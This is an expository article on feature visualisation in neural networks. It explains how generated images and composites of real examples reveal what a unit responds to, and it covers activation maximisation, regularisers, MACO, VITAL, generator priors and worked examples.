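# Showing what a neural network unit responds to: generated images and composites of real examples

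## What a picture of a unit can be asked to show

Neural networks that classify or generate images pass numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training determines the details of that arithmetic, so the people who build a network do not know in advance what its internal quantities track. One way to find out is to look at images that make a chosen quantity large. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces this practice to a 1950s neuroscience experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call the images that make a cell fire strongly its preferred stimuli. For an artificial network, researchers can look for preferred stimuli among real photographs or compute new ones, and the two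 methods can produce images that look different.

### From pixels to activations

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. In a convolutional network, the kind of vision model on which much of this research began, the first layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, say three pixels by three. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, adds up the products and usually replaces a negative total with zero, a step called ReLU. It repeats this across the image to produce a new grid, called a channel, with one number per position. The next layer takes the channels as its input. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on these methods, describes the usual progression: edges and simple textures in the early layers, then more complex patterns, then objects and their parts, and finally layers that turn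 these into class scores. The edge detectors are the least disputed part of this progression, and *Curve Detectors* reports wide agreement among researchers that they often form in the first convolutional layer.

A unit is any quantity inside a network that has a single numerical value for an image or for a position in it, and that value is its activation. The smallest unit is a neuron, which in a convolutional network is one channel at one position. A whole channel can also be a unit, with the sum of its values over all positions as its activation. A direction can be a unit too. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, treats a layer's activations as the coordinates of a vector, and a direction is a weighted sum of those coordinates. A neuron is the direction in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

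A unit in an early layer depends on only a small part of the image, its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a rule for its width. The calculation starts at the unit with a width of r = 1 and works back towards the image. Each layer changes r into s·r + (k − s), where k is the width of the filter and s is the stride, the number of places the filter moves at each step. Three layers of filters three pixels wide, each moving one place at a time, give widths of 3, 5 and 7. If the layer nearest the image moves two places at a time, the last width becomes 2·5 + 1 = 11. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) shows that the influence of the pixels follows a bell curve and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. A full photograph shown as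 an example for an early unit therefore consists mostly of pixels that have no effect on the unit.

Vision transformers, the other common design, divide the image into square patches, keep a vector of activations for each patch and let the patches exchange information through the layers. A unit's activation at one patch can therefore depend on distant parts of the image. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, cautions that neurons in later layers may respond to content that is no longer at its original position. Highlighting the patch where a unit is active is thus at best a rough way to locate what activated it.

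### Why one unit may respond to unrelated things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one kind of thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper argues that the neuron responds to these separately, not to some subtle property that cats and cars share, because images computed for it show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork as distinct things. A single picture of such a unit will either leave out some of what activates it or blend the cases into an object that does not exist.

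The usual explanation is superposition. A layer of m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more than m features has to use directions that overlap. This can work because most features are absent from most images. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a layer of two neurons represents three features as arrows in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. When only one feature is present, a readout along its own arrow gives its full value, and readouts along the other two give minus half of it, which ReLU sets to zero, so the values of all three features are recovered without error. When all three are present in equal strength, the arrows cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as for an image that contains none of them. Each neuron responds to at least two of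 the features.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two features have directions at right angles to each other, and both directions are at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, then both neurons respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap. Shi and colleagues also review work on networks with enough dimensions to give each feature its own, where the random starting weights put several features on one neuron and training left them there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis and notes that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves establish it.

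Whatever the cause, researchers have responded by looking for better directions than those of individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns such directions from a layer's activations. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, train theirs on the patch vectors of vision transformers. If h is one such vector, the encoder computes f = ReLU(E(h − b) + c), a list much longer than h (24,576 entries in one of their models), and the decoder rebuilds the original as ĥ = D·f + b. E and D are tables of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the amount of activity in f, so that only a few entries are active for any one patch. Each entry of f is the activation of one SAE feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's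 direction in the layer. In a model that identifies birds, one entry might respond to blue plumage.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find features that inspecting single neurons has missed, such as the curve detectors reported in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). But an SAE feature isn't guaranteed to have a single meaning, and an SAE may split one feature of the network into several. Someone also still has to work out what each SAE feature responds to, as with any other unit.

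### Three questions behind one picture

The question "What does this unit respond to?" combines three questions that have different mathematical forms. We write a(x) for the unit's activation on an image x.

One question about a unit is which real inputs activate it. The full answer is a probability distribution, p(x | a(x) ≥ t), over the images x whose activation a(x) reaches some threshold t. This is p(x), the frequency of each image in the data, restricted to the images that pass the threshold and rescaled to sum to one. The answer therefore depends on the data as well as the unit, and replacing street scenes with X-rays would change it even if the model's weights stayed the same. It also depends on t. A common practice is to show the nine images with the highest activation, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that these may represent only one of several kinds of thing the unit responds to.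 With a dataset, one can also look at images that activate the unit moderately or barely.

A different question is which possible input would activate the unit most. In symbols, this is x* = argmax a(x), where the search runs over every setting of the pixels from black to white. The formula no longer includes p(x), so the resulting image need not resemble anything a camera has recorded. The answer is a single point (or a set of tied points), so it doesn't show what activates the unit at half strength. The image may also activate other units. Nguyen and colleagues observe that an image computed to maximise the score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look similar.

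In practice, people who search for x* usually maximise a(x) − R(x), where R is a penalty on unnatural images. If R(x) = −λ·log p(x), rarer images are penalised more, so the result depends on the data as well as the unit. A larger λ pulls the result further towards common images, but the picture alone does not show how much of it is due to the unit and how much to the penalty.

The remaining question is what the model does when the unit is forced on. Answering it requires an intervention, because inputs alone can't show the effect. Researchers run the model, overwrite the unit's activation with a chosen value v, run the later layers on the result, and compare the output with the original. Stevens and colleagues describe this procedure for SAE features. They encode h, keep the reconstruction error h − ĥ, change one entry of f, decode, and add the error back. This simplifies to h′ = h + (v −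 f_i)·d_i, where f_i is the old value of the entry and d_i is its column of D. Forcing a feature on therefore means adding a multiple of its direction to the layer's activation, which researchers call steering. If M stands for the later layers, the effect is M(h′) − M(h), which may vary with the image and with v. For a classifier, this difference is a change in class scores. It can be viewed directly as an image only if the model generates images.

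The last answer need not match the other two, because the layers before the unit determine a(x), while the layers after it determine what its activation does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but pushes the output towards war when amplified. The two subjects are related, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but nobody would guess one from the other. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores features separately on how closely they follow the model's input and on their relation to the output. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, with "a decoder can read this feature accurately from the activations" at level two and "intervening on this feature moves behaviour" at level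 five.

### One edge detector, three answers

A made-up unit shows how much the answers can differ. Its receptive field is three vertical strips, and its only inputs are their brightness values, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The weights are −1 on the left strip, 0 on the middle and +1 on the right, so the activation is the right strip's brightness minus the left's, or zero if that is negative. The unit therefore detects edges that are dark on the left and light on the right.

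Suppose all the model's photographs come from one street. The unit's input shows a wall whose brightness varies with the weather between 0.4 and 0.8 and averages 0.6. Sometimes a green lamp post covers the left strip and makes it 0.3 darker than the wall. The activation is 0.3 whenever the post is there, whatever the weather, and 0 otherwise, because the strips then match. The real inputs that activate this unit are pictures of a green post against a mid-grey wall.

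The input that activates the unit most has a black strip on the left and a white strip on the right. It produces an activation of 1, more than three times the highest from any of the photographs, and contains no green, no post and no wall. The middle strip can hold anything without changing the activation, because its weight is zero. If the search starts from random noise and changes only what raises the activation, the noise in the middle strip will remain.

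The right-hand strip is white in the computed image, but in the photographs it is no brighter when the post is present than when it is absent. The unit uses this strip to cancel out the effect of the weather. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) explains that a linear model's weights have to filter out distractors as well as pick up the signal, so they do not usually point in the direction of the signal. *Learning Explanations from Language Data* (2018) quotes the formula for the signal's pattern, which is the covariance of each input with the output, divided by the variance of the output. For the three strips, this gives −1, 0 and 0, while the weights are −1, 0 and +1. An average of real examples, compared with the average photograph, would show the signal's pattern (a darker left strip and nothing else), while a computed image shows the weights.

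If a later layer adds up this unit's activations at regular intervals across the image and passes the total to the score for "fence", then forcing the unit to 1 at those positions in a photograph of the bare wall raises that score. This effect could not be predicted from the lamp post or the black and white strips. Both pictures would have been the same if the later layers had ignored the unit, although forcing it on would then have changed nothing.

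All three answers are correct, but a reader can mistake one for another. For example, a reader might conclude from the street photographs that the unit detects green posts, and so expect it not to respond to a black door frame.

### Two families of method

Generative feature visualisation covers every method that creates a new image, whether by adjusting pixels, by searching among the outputs of a trained image generator, or by steering a generator so that it draws the feature (which bears on the forced-on question, not on the maximum). Its main risk is confabulated detail, content that comes from the procedure rather than from what the unit responds to. Olah and colleagues defend computed images by arguing that everything in them was put there to make the neuron fire more. The middle strip of the edge detector is a small exception. A trained generator makes a larger one, because it would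 fill that strip with something plausible, and *Feature Visualization* concedes that with a learned prior it may be unclear what came from the model under study and what came from the prior. The other family has no settled name, but can be called exemplar compositing. It builds the picture by cropping, masking or averaging exemplars, which are real images or parts of them chosen for the activation they produce. Its raw material is all real, so the main risk is a confound, something that appears alongside the feature but doesn't drive the unit. If the top images for a channel show a dog and a tennis ball, as in the example from *Learned Features*, they do not settle whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both. Cropping to the receptive field removes confounds outside it, such as the street around the lamp post, but not those inside it, such as the green.

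## Generating an image by optimising its pixels

### The search, step by step

Activation maximisation computes a picture of a unit from scratch, using the same calculus that trains a network. During training, an algorithm works out how the network's error would change with each weight and adjusts the weights accordingly. In activation maximisation the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Nguyen and colleagues, who credit the method to Erhan, Bengio and others in 2009, write one step as

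x_{t+1} = x_t + ε · ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t

The starting image x_0 is random noise. The gradient ∂a/∂x gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. The program multiplies the gradient by a small step size ε, adds the result to the image, runs the new image through the network and repeats. It stops after a fixed number of steps or once the activation reaches a target. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses 1,000 steps, and most images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560.

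For the three-strip edge detector, the gradient is −1 for the left strip, 0 for the middle and +1 for the right whenever the right strip is brighter than the left. Each step darkens the left strip, brightens the right one and leaves the middle one unchanged, until the outer strips reach black and white. If the starting noise makes the left strip brighter, the activation and the gradient are both zero, and the search has to restart from a new image. In a deep network, the gradient changes from step to step, and the search climbs to a nearby peak in activation, which may not be the highest.

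The same procedure works for a neuron, a channel, a direction or an SAE feature. For a class, the search can maximise either the raw score a_i or the probability that the classifier computes from the raw scores with the softmax formula, s_i = exp(a_i)/Σ_j exp(a_j). A search can raise s_i just by lowering the scores of the other classes. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from the raw scores. Nguyen and colleagues favour maximising the logarithm of s_i, which excludes features the class shares with similar classes.

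### Why the plain search returns noise

With no restriction on the pixels, the search rarely produces anything recognisable. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that looks like coloured static to a person but that CaffeNet, an early classifier, labels as a bell pepper.

The number of pixels is part of the reason. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. Suppose that changing any one of them by 1 changes the activation by only 0.001. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 is hard to see, but changing every value by 0.02 in the direction that increases the activation raises it by about 3. These changes need not form a shape, and nothing in the objective favours changes that do. They usually form high-frequency patterns, which alternate over a few pixels.

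The network's design also contributes to the noise. *Feature Visualization* points to layers whose filters move more than one place at a time, and to pooling layers, which summarise small blocks of values. Both leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the search then copies into the image. The article says this does not fully explain the noise, which it also relates to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) notes that the noise is weaker in networks trained to resist such alterations.

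### What the regularisers do

To get a readable picture, researchers subtract the penalty on unnatural images and maximise a(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the penalty's strength. Each step follows the gradient of the activation upwards and the gradient of the penalty downwards. Some methods blur the image slightly at every step instead of using a formula for R. Others shrink all pixel values slightly towards the average image, which Nguyen and colleagues show is equivalent to assuming that images follow a bell curve around that average.

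Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. This suppresses noise, but it also weakens real edges, which consist of such differences. For the edge detector, let R be the sum of the squared differences between adjacent strips, and let λ be 2. The search previously gave black and white at the sides. It now gives strips of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, or the same steps at another overall brightness. The contrast has halved, and the middle strip has become the average of its neighbours, although the unit's activation doesn't depend on it.

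With jitter, the program shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each step, and often rotates or rescales it too, so that the search maximises the average activation over many transformed copies. A pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next reverses when it moves by one pixel, so its effects tend to cancel, while a broad shape hardly changes. *Feature Visualization* uses shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5 per cent. These older remedies are still used. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations to visualise SAE features, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses random transformations to visualise directions that stand for concepts such as "car".

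In frequency-space parameterisation, the search adjusts waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of striped waves of different widths and directions, and the Fourier transform converts between pixels and waves. Olah and colleagues scale the waves so that a step of a given size changes broad waves more than narrow ones, and they treat colours in a similar way. The maxima stay the same, but the search takes a different route and so may reach a different one. Narrow waves can still build up if the gradient keeps increasing them. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether the technique only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser.

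### MACO's fixed spectrum

Fel and colleagues found that this method fails on newer networks, however many transformations they added. They used a vision transformer to generate images for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and measured the average strength of each wave in the images. The narrow waves were much stronger than in photographs, which was not the case for images generated with older networks such as VGG.

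Their method, MACO, rules this out in advance. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its bright bands fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and changes only the phases during the search. It needs no λ, and its only transformations are added noise and random crops. They chose to vary the phase because psychophysical experiments show that people rely on it more than on magnitude to recognise objects.

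Because MACO fixes the spectrum, all its images contain the same amount of broad and fine structure, whatever the unit responds to. Even the image for a unit that responds to a smooth patch of sky must contain the usual amount of fine detail. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the natural spectrum. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which starts from a photograph instead of noise, found that a fixed spectrum made its images noisier and lower in contrast, and concluded that the method was over-constrained for that purpose.

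MACO partly deals with leftover starting noise. It averages the gradients over the whole search and hides regions that changed little by making them transparent. For the edge detector, such a mask would hide the middle strip.

Fel and colleagues showed MACO's class images to six other classifiers, which recognised between 48 and 97 per cent of them, depending on the pair of networks. For images made by the older frequency-space method, the range was 20 to 64 per cent. In a study with 174 participants, people saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and judged which would activate a class unit more. Those who had seen MACO images did significantly better than those who had seen images made by the older method. The latter group did not differ significantly from people who had seen no visualisation. The study covered only output units and had no group that saw real examples.

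Later results vary widely with the network and the type of unit. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to draw the six units that contributed most to a classifier's decision, and tested whether the drawing preserved what led to that decision. Top-1 accuracy was 92 per cent for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. For a vision transformer, it was 11 per cent with the network's own neurons and 99 per cent with SAE features. An unreadable or misleading picture can therefore come from the choice of unit rather than the image method.

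### What optimisation can say about causes

*Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation separates "the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". The search changes a pixel only if doing so raises the activation, so the image computed for the edge detector has no trace of the green lamp post.

Some examples support this. Maximising the activation of the neurons studied in *Curve Detectors* produces images of curves, and *Curve Detectors* counts this as causal evidence. In a more surprising example, Nguyen and colleagues used a trained image generator as the prior and searched for images that would make a captioning network write that a bird was sitting on a branch. They got branches and no birds. When they edited the bird out of a photograph of a bird on a branch, the network still mentioned a bird. A collection of photographs that produced the caption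 could have concealed this error, because most would presumably have contained both a bird and a branch.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimised images for a model that predicts human brain activity. They chose brain regions where neuroscientists already know what kind of image produces a response, so they could compare the results with independent evidence. For the region associated with faces, the optimised image contained face-like features, and the predicted response was about four times that for a photograph of a face. They describe such images as adversarial super-stimuli rather than typical examples. The search therefore found the right kind of content, but real images may never take that form or produce so strong a response.

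The causal argument is strongest for the unregularised search, which changes pixels only to increase the unit's activation, but that search produces static. The static does activate the unit, so showing that a pattern causes activation does not show that it matters when the network processes photographs. Every remedy for the static adds a second reason for pixels to change. In the edge detector's total-variation image, for example, the penalty produces the grey middle strip.

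Fel and colleagues measured how much this matters by removing parts of MACO one at a time. Removing the random crops and added noise raised the average class score from about 5 to 11.7, and the images were further from photographs on both of the paper's measures. A regularised image is therefore one of many that activate the unit strongly, and the regulariser has ruled out others that activate it more. This weakens the evidence that maximising the activation produced each feature of the picture. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes a similar criticism of hand-designed regularisers, including MACO's, as part of its case for a rival method.

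It is risky to infer how a network works from the style of its generated images. Zhu and Cangelosi obtained repeated ladybirds and butterflies from MobileNet, a small convolutional network, and took the repetition as a sign that the network relies on local features. Nguyen and colleagues had earlier considered the same explanation for images of scattered bell pepper pieces, but noted that the search method could also be responsible, because a search that changes individual pixels can raise the activation more easily by adding another local detail than by arranging a whole object. The images alone don't show whether the repetition comes from the network or from the search.

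### One maximum and many responses

A single image that maximises a unit's activation gives little information about what activates the unit moderately, and stopping the search early does not help. For the edge detector, stopping early could produce an image with an activation of 0.3, but that image would be an intermediate step towards the maximum rather than a typical example of what produces that value.

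Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starting images often lead to similar results, so trying several may not reveal the different things a polysemantic unit responds to. One solution they describe is to sort training photographs into groups and start each search from the average image of a group. Olah and colleagues instead optimise several images together, adding a diversity term that favours differences between them.

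Their diversity term compares the images by the combinations of channels they activate. Each image gets a table G, whose entry G_ij is the product of the activations of channels i and j, summed over all positions. The entry is large when the two channels are active in the same places, wherever in the image those places are. The diversity term is the negative of the total cosine similarity between all pairs of tables, each treated as a long vector, so it rises as the tables become less alike.

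For one InceptionV1 unit, the ordinary search produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all of them shared a fur-like texture. The dataset examples broadly agreed and included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. For another unit, the term produced cats, foxes and cars. The diversity term therefore partly answers the objection about a second response. However, "Feature Visualization" warns that the pressure to differ can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. Someone who sees eyes in one of four pictures still has to check whether the unit needs them. Nguyen and colleagues add that there is no principled way to decide how different the images should be, or by what measure. And because every image in the set is still a maximum, the set doesn't show what activates the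 unit moderately.

### VITAL: matching real images instead of maximising

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts from noise and adjusts pixels like the other methods, but it tries to match the distribution of activations that real photographs produce in several layers, rather than maximise the activation. For a class, the reference photographs are 50 random training images of that class. For a unit inside the network, the references are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

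The comparison treats each channel separately and ignores position. Suppose a channel has the values 5, 0 and 1 at three positions of the generated image, and the reference images, after sorting and averaging, have 0, 2 and 3. The method matches the values by rank, so the targets for the three positions are 3, 0 and 2. The loss is the mean squared difference, here (4 + 0 + 1)/3, and the search reduces it, for example by lowering the 5 towards 3. This discourages the repeated motifs of earlier methods, since a picture with twenty dog noses has far more strong nose activations than a typical photograph. The method still uses small penalties on total variation and the size of pixel values.

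Matching photographs would also copy whatever accompanies the feature. Görgün and colleagues give the example of grass around birds when the unit responds to beaks. For units inside the network, they multiply each activation by a relevance score before comparing. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the unit and works backwards, dividing its activation among the earlier values that contributed to it. Suppose the street photographs were the references for the edge detector, and an earlier layer had a channel for green. Plain matching would make the post green. The green channel contributes nothing to the edge detector, so its relevance is zero and weighted matching would not push the post towards green.

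For classes, however, the main results use no relevance weighting. The loss then contains neither the class score nor the weights that produce it, so the class influences the generated image only through the photographs that represent it. When the authors applied the weighting to a mushroom class, the stem disappeared and the cap and its colouring remained. They describe this as a trade-off between an image that people understand and one that is faithful to the model's reasoning.

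The tests covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with three images per class. The table shows how often the network under study assigned the images to their intended classes, and how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, did the same. "Fourier" is the 2017 frequency-space method, and DeepInversion is an earlier method that combines the class score with statistics of real features.

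| Images | ResNet50, own verdict (%) | ResNet50, CLIP (%) | ViT-L-16, own verdict (%) | ViT-L-16, CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 1.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 44.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 99.8 | 68.2 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 64.8 |

CLIP recognised VITAL's images about as often as photographs, and slightly more often for the transformer. This strongly suggests that the images depict the class clearly, but it is weak evidence about the network, because CLIP would also recognise a good encyclopaedia drawing of the class.

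The supplement to *VITAL* reports a test in which the reference set was contaminated with images from other classes. With 20 of these, CLIP's accuracy on the generated pictures fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent, while ResNet50 still assigned 99.9 per cent of them to the right class. ResNet50 had not changed, so the difference between the pictures came entirely from the references, and ResNet50's own classifications did not reveal it.

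For 90 units inside ResNet50, the supplement compares generated images with the 50 photographs that activate each unit most. Its measure can be read as the chance that a generated image activates the unit more strongly than one of these photographs does. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for Fourier and 0.26 for MACO. Fourier and MACO try to maximise activation, but their images usually activated the units less than these photographs did, at least with the settings used here. This is another reason not to assume that a regularised image is the one that activates a unit most.

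In the first of two user studies, 58 volunteers completed three tasks:

- They rated from 1 to 5 how well a picture matched a class name, for ten classes. VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods.
- They rated how well a picture of an inner unit matched the image crops that activate it most, for ten units. VITAL again had about a tenfold advantage in high ratings, here over MACO.
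- They described a class picture in their own words, and a language model scored the closeness of the description to the true label. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than the others'.

The second task favours VITAL because it builds its pictures from crops chosen in the same way. The first and third measure whether people can recognise the class, not what the network uses. The second study, with 42 participants, comes closer to testing the network's behaviour because it repeats the covered-photograph task from the MACO study. For nine inner units, people answered correctly 95.2 per cent of the time with VITAL, 88.9 per cent with MACO and 87.3 per cent with Fourier. For four class units, the figures were 100, 92.9 and 90.5 per cent, and DeepInversion also reached 100. VITAL's advantage is much smaller than in the ratings and rests on only 13 units. The paper gives no scores for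 people who saw no pictures or who saw the reference photographs themselves.

Because VITAL uses real data, it produces recognisable pictures for networks on which earlier methods fail, and it can separate a unit's different responses. For a channel that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, Görgün and colleagues grouped the reference patches and generated a picture from each group. However, the method needs suitable images, and confounds in those images carry over into the pictures unless the relevance scores remove them. It also loses spatial structure, because the matching ignores position. Görgün and colleagues report distorted animals and trouble with complex subjects such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners.

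## Generating an image with a learned image prior

Hand-made penalties such as total variation favour smooth images, but many smooth images look nothing like a photograph. A neural network trained on photographs can constrain the images much more tightly. It learns that grass is usually green and that an animal's legs join its body, so a search that relies on it produces images whose contents people can recognise. It also learns which things tend to appear together, and the images reflect those associations too.

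### The objective

Let p(x) be the probability that the learned prior gives to an image x. The search then looks for the image that maximises

log p(x) + λ·a(x)

Here λ multiplies the activation instead of the penalty, so a larger λ weakens the influence of the prior.

Nobody can write down a formula for p(x), the probability density of photographs, but a search that moves in small steps needs only the gradient of log p(x). In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) estimate this gradient with a network trained to remove random noise from images. If C(x) is the cleaned-up version of x and σ² is the variance of the noise used in training, then (C(x) − x)/σ² approximates the gradient, so the network's correction to an image points towards more probable images. Each step of the search adds some of this correction, some of the gradient that raises the activation,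 and a little fresh noise. The two gradients have separate weights, and setting the prior's weight to zero produces unrecognisable images again, as in the search without a prior.

The fresh noise keeps the search from settling on one best image. With suitable step sizes, the search visits images roughly in proportion to p(x)·exp(λ·a(x)). *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a reason to use this distribution. Among all distributions of images whose average activation reaches a chosen level, it is the closest to p(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old).

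### Why the best image of a tennis ball contains a dog

Suppose a unit responds to tennis balls, with an activation of 4 for a ball alone, 3.5 for a ball with a dog and 0 for anything without a ball. In the data, 9 per cent of images show a ball and a dog, 1 per cent a ball alone, 20 per cent a dog alone and 70 per cent neither. For simplicity, assume that each kind is a single image and that the prior has learned these frequencies exactly. The last three columns give log p(x) + λ·a(x), using natural logarithms.

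| Image | p | a | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball alone | 0.01 | 4 | −2.61 | 3.39 | 15.39 |
| Ball and dog | 0.09 | 3.5 | −0.66 | 4.59 | 15.09 |
| Dog alone | 0.20 | 0 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Neither | 0.70 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.36 |

The image with both the ball and the dog scores higher than the image with neither when 3.5λ exceeds ln(0.70/0.09) = 2.05, which requires λ above 0.59. The image with the ball alone scores higher than the image with both when 0.5λ exceeds ln(0.09/0.01) = 2.20, which requires λ above 4.39. For λ between about 0.6 and 4.4, the best image contains a dog even though adding the dog lowers the activation term by 0.5λ, because it also raises log p(x) by 2.20.

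Someone who didn't already know what the unit responds to would have no reason to choose a λ above 4.4. A very large λ is also risky in practice, because the prior then has little influence and the search can exploit any flaw in it.

Drawing many images from p(x)·exp(λ·a(x)), where p(x) is the image prior and a(x) is the unit's activation, is more informative than taking the single best one. Suppose images of a ball with a dog are nine times as common under the prior as images of a ball alone, but their activation is lower by 0.5. The ratio of the first kind to the second among the drawn images is then 9·exp(−0.5λ), which is about 3.3 when λ is 2. Among twenty such images, four or five would show a ball without a dog, and measuring the activations would show that the unit responds more strongly to these than to the rest.

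Whole photographs chosen by their activation have the same fault. If a researcher keeps every photograph with an activation of at least 3, nine in ten will contain a dog, because 9 per cent of all the photographs show a ball with a dog and only 1 per cent show a ball alone. Ranking the photographs by activation would put the balls without dogs at the top, but only because every one of them scores exactly 4 in this example. In real photographs, the size and lighting of the ball would also change the activation. If they often changed it by more than half a point, photographs with both a ball and a dog could dominate the top of the ranking too, because they are nine times as common as those with a ball alone.

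### Deep generator networks

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the hand-made penalties with a trained generator, a network G that turns a list of numbers y, called a code, into an image. They took G from earlier work, where it was trained to reverse part of the classifier CaffeNet. Given a late layer's activations for a photograph, G had to produce an image that was close to the original in pixels and features, and that a second network couldn't distinguish from a real photograph.

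During the search, G and the network under study stay fixed, and only the code y changes. The gradient runs from the unit back to the image, then through G to y. The objective is a(G(y)) − 0.005·‖y‖, where ‖y‖ is the length of the vector y. The program also keeps each entry of y within a range based on real photographs. The prior limits the search to images that G can generate, rather than adding a log p(x) term to the objective.

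Nguyen and colleagues argue for using generated images over real ones. A photograph of a lawn mower on grass does not show whether the unit responds to the grass, but if an image computed for the lawn-mower unit contains grass, "we can be more confident" that the unit does. This argument is incomplete because, as the tennis-ball calculation shows, a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns may draw grass whether or not the grass affects the unit.

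They tested whether the pictures reflect the unit or the prior. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered copies. One set of copies had images cut into quarters and rearranged, another had its colour channels swapped, and the third was blurred. The same generator produced pictures of the altered classes with cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail. This is good evidence that a strong prior does not simply overwrite what a unit has learned. But the altered classes only tested features that activate the unit and are rare in the prior, not features like the dog, which is common in the prior and slightly lowers the activation.

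A learned prior doesn't always add the usual companion: in the captioning example, the images showed branches without the bird.

Comparing pictures made with the same generator is safer than interpreting a single picture. Nguyen and colleagues ran the search on copies of a classifier saved at different points in its training. The pictures for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean early on, then gradually changed to show the garment itself by about 300,000 training steps. The generator stayed the same, so the change came from the classifier.

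The method drew the faces of people and animals badly, and its pictures got worse the more a network's design differed from CaffeNet's. The search settings were also chosen to give the best-looking pictures. A unit's activation showed no correlation with how recognisable its picture was, so a clear picture is not a sign of a strong response.

The pictures also lacked variety. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, *Plug & Play Generative Networks* reports that nearly every image was a close-up of one plant against a green background, much like the nine training photographs with the highest activation. A later version of the method added a learned prior over the codes and produced images about as varied as random photographs of the class.

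### Searching for words instead of pixels

Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps, guided by a text prompt. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for the prompt. It starts with a sentence containing blanks, which BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, completes. A diffusion model called Stable Diffusion draws the completed sentence, and the image is passed to the classifier under study to measure the activation. The search changes only a short list of vectors placed in front of the sentence, and these vectors affect which words BERT picks.

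Words can't change gradually, so DEXTER uses a mathematical technique called the Gumbel-softmax to pass a gradient through the choice of word. The gradient is still very weak when it reaches the vectors, so the program records which words have produced the highest activations so far and also trains the vectors to make BERT predict those words.

Carnemolla and colleagues compared prompts on 30 ImageNet classes, with 100 images for each. DEXTER's prompts had an average activation score of 75.4, against 64.7 for the class name alone and 59.9 for descriptions written by ChatGPT. Without the memory for good words, DEXTER's score fell to 11.8. Nearly all of the gain over the class name came from the 15 classes chosen for spurious features, which belong to the surroundings rather than the object. On those classes, DEXTER's prompts scored 63.0 and the class name scored 43.1. On the other 15, the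 scores were 87.9 and 86.4. The search is therefore most useful when the classifier relies on something that the class name does not mention.

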